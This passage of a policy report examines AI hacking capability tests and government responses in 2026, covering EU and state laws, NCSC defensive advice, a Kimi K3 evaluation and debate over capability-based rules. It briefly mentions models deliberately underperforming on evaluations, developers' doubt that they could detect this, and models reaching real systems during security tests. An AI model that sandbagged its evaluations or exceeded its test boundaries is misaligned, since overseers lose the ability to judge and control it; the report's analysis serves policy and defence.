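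*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real-world systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. From January 2027, California will publish anonymised yearly summaries of critical incidents, but the summaries may leave out events like these.

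The European Union defines the risk more broadly. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how developers can meet those duties. Developers who don't sign the code must still meet them.

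Every signatory to the safety part of the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber-offence. Cyber-offence includes making large attacks much easier for unskilled people and greatly increasing the damage that skilled attackers can do, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities. To meet this requirement, a developer must do more than show that its model fails to complete attacks without human help.

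Signatories must use state-of-the-art evaluations. They must put as much effort into elicitation as realistic attackers could, and try to prevent a model from deliberately underperforming. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The results go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

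These demands address several of the faults in hacking tests, but existing methods can't fully meet them. Uplift trials take months, and OpenAI doubts that it could reliably detect a model secretly underperforming. The code also lets developers decide how much risk they will accept, so neither Europe nor California sets a pass mark for hacking tests.

### Warnings to businesses

Security agencies can act on test results faster than legislators can. AISI began giving defensive advice when it published its results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI also said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform attack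 and defence within months.

The most detailed advice followed the Zero Energy results. The NCSC had reviewed the network's design, so it knew what the test covered. On 1 December, the day AISI published the results, the agency responded with NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It gave them three priorities:

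- Disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need to be there, watch the rest continuously and install security updates on them within hours.
- Replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor. Until then, assume that an attacker may already be inside them.
- Strengthen everything else with passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups and practice in responding to attacks.

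The NCSC said the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", according to KBY Technologies. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic government standards. It added that such attacks would probably be detectable, though this helps only if someone responds in time.

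The agency's first priority is the edge of the network, which Zero Energy tested least because the router mistake let the models bypass it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a company's edge would keep an AI agent out. But it shows that an agent with access to the internal systems may be hard to stop, which makes the edge more important. The NCSC accepts that none of its advice is new, and the advice would still be sensible if AISI had overestimated the models, because ordinary criminals also exploit old and exposed systems.

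The urgency of the advice depends more on the test results. Updating within hours leaves less time to check that an update won't break something, and replacing old systems is expensive. Organisations have to decide whether to make these changes now or over several years. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on their recent lag behind closed models. If the lag grew, organisations would have more time, but few would regret having removed an old server early.

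Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. This is only weak evidence that the warnings were wrong, because delays and gaps in the public record could hide some increase. Another warning, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Simulated networks cannot test that prediction, because it depends on attackers' decisions as well as their tools.

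The British government also uses the results to decide where AI might help defenders. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes trials of frontier models in public-sector cyber defence and cites AISI's evaluations as background. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems, investigate alerts and automate responses. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. A faulty automated defence may shut down its own company's systems, while an attacker whose attempt fails can usually try again.

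### Kimi K3 and the argument over Chinese models

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. They published their assessment on 23 July, a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to make its parameters available. Officials could therefore learn roughly what the model could do before the public could run it privately.

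ExploitBench, the main test, gives a model credit for each stage it completes in exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome, from reaching the faulty code to running its own code on the target. Kimi scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. But Kimi never reached the final stage, which the leading US models reached on an average of 20 flaws. This difference is too large to be luck, since even a model with a true success rate of 9% would fail on all 41 flaws only about 2% of the time.

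The evaluators also ran Kimi on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack of 32 steps.

| | Average step reached |
|---|---|
| Leading US models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

However, Kimi finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, concludes that Kimi can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

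Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the assessment as evidence of American leadership. That is a fair reading, since the comparison found that American models could break into networks more often. But a company with a poorly protected network needs to know whether a model that anyone can download could break in. The result from The Last Ones suggests that Kimi K3 sometimes could, although the simulation had no defenders and contained a deliberately planted attack route.

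CAISI also places models on a single scale of cyber ability, on which a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. A gap of d points means the odds differ by a factor of 10^(d/400). If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points lower solves about 9%, because its odds are 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 1.

Kimi's position on the scale comes from ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the evaluators could run. The other models' positions come from many tasks in several areas of hacking. Kimi's position may therefore reflect a particular weakness in writing exploits. On simulated networks, which also require exploration and planning, Kimi got further than GLM-5.2 and completed an attack. NIST calls the assessment preliminary and gives Kimi's overall score a wider margin of error than the others.

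Even the trend could be interpreted in different ways. Three days before the assessment, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) had emphasised AISI's finding that open-weight models were catching up in hacking. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, but the finding was AISI's. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) might help to explain the remaining gap. If so, restricting access to US models could affect how fast Chinese models improve.

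The comparison soon went out of date, as Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Moonshot also published Kimi K3's parameters under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. No government can recall a model that people have downloaded, and criminals are unlikely to obey a licence. The July assessment was therefore more useful for preparing defences than for controlling the model.

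### Commitments to the White House

In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS describes the US government's approach as pro-innovation and anti-regulation. The government has since asked more of developers, but mainly through agreements. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

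Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies should therefore have auditors a month before the standards are due and a year before audits begin under Illinois law. This speed is the main advantage of a voluntary agreement, but a company can withdraw when a commitment becomes expensive, which is the main weakness. Under the Illinois law, the state can fine a company that skips its audit.

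In early December, The New York Times reported a much more restrictive government request, as Digg relayed in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The National Security Agency had reportedly asked the two companies to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and private messages. Further work would be limited to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses that their models had found.

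On 5 December, the two companies responded in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

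The government's reported request for a pause, the most restrictive measure, is based on real weaknesses found by a model rather than on a benchmark score. Finding such a weakness in a widely used code shows a model's ability directly, much as Mythos Preview's zero-days did. But this is also the evidence that the public can check least. Outsiders can't judge whether a pause would be proportionate without knowing how serious the weaknesses are, and publishing the details could help attackers.

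### Do the scores justify rules?

One argument for acting on imperfect measures is that laws take effect slowly. Illinois adopted its audit requirement in July 2026, and audits begin almost eighteen months later. At AISI's estimated doubling times, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow five- to fourteenfold in that time. A legislature that waits for conclusive evidence may therefore write rules for models that have long been replaced.

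IAPS urged policymakers to treat Mythos Preview and the trend behind it as a national security risk requiring urgent action. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* for rapid investment in cyber defence, because most assessments suggest that China either already has similar abilities or will develop them within about a year. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is comparable to a US model released four months earlier, which suggests that China may need less time than that.

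The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts wrote for governments, calls the difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The experts are confident that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their hacking operations, but uncertain whether it has made attacks more frequent or severe overall, and whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. They published the report in February 2026, before Mythos Preview and Astra appeared. Those models removed much of the doubt about whether AI can carry out long attacks, but the total harm is still uncertain.

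High scores can also lead governments to overestimate attackers. A writer for War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, argues that defensive AI won't close the gap soon, but also describes an older view among cybersecurity scholars. In that view, attackers succeed because organisations manage their defences badly, and greater hacking ability rarely produces decisive political results. The Binance theft fits the first part of this view, since the attackers relied largely on deceiving employees and on reused passwords.

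In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case against relying on capability forecasts. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and institutions change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended work. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and strengthening society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

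This argument works well for many of the measures governments have taken. Removing an old server helps whether the best model can attack a network in five hours or fifty, so a company doesn't need an accurate forecast to justify it. The argument is weaker as a reason to stop measuring capability. Without the Zero Energy results, the NCSC would have had less reason to ask for updates within hours instead of days. Resilience also depends on scarce labour, such as that of overloaded open-source maintainers, and capability tests help people decide which repairs to make first.

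The difference between checkable and open-ended work may matter less in hacking than in other fields, because an exploit either works or fails. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* points out that a hacking agent can discard a false idea in seconds, while a biologist may spend weeks testing one. A high score on a hacking test therefore reflects real ability more closely than a high score on biology questions. Avoiding detection and choosing worthwhile targets are harder to check automatically, and the tests cover them less well.

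That essay's title refers to another objection, which is that claims about danger protect established companies from competition. Yann LeCun made the same accusation when Anthropic published its account of the 2025 espionage campaign. The companies that warn about dangerous models are often the ones that can best afford audits, monitoring and specialist testers. They also decide who gets access to their strongest models. Just Security, a law and policy site, warns of geopolitical tension when only a few can use far superior models.

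The state laws give only limited support to this charge. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the most demanding duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of $500 million and unlikely to drive a competitor out of business. But some duties, such as reporting incidents, apply to every developer of a frontier model. A company that grows past the revenue threshold must also pay for a framework and, in Illinois, an audit, and a much larger rival can afford these costs more easily.

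Anthropic answered part of the objection that regulation favours incumbents in 2024, when it argued that tests could quickly identify models that pose no catastrophic risk and spare them further delay. It also argued that regulation should treat open-weight and closed models alike unless measurements showed a difference in risk. These principles protect competitors only if the tests are reliable, and a developer that designed the tests could introduce faults that favour its own products. The objection is therefore a good reason to use independent evaluators, but it isn't evidence that a result is false. AISI doesn't sell models, and its results confirm that models' hacking ability has risen quickly.

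These laws cover developers based on computing power and, in the American states, revenue. None uses test scores. Computing power is a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. But a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's hacking score can't be known until the model exists. A score also depends on the scaffold, the token budget and the effort put into elicitation, so if a law set its limit by score, a developer close to that limit would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

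SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. The department must consider whether developers could tell in advance that the law covered them and whether outsiders could verify it. A definition based on computing power meets both criteria more easily than one based on a hacking score, even if the score is the better measure of danger.
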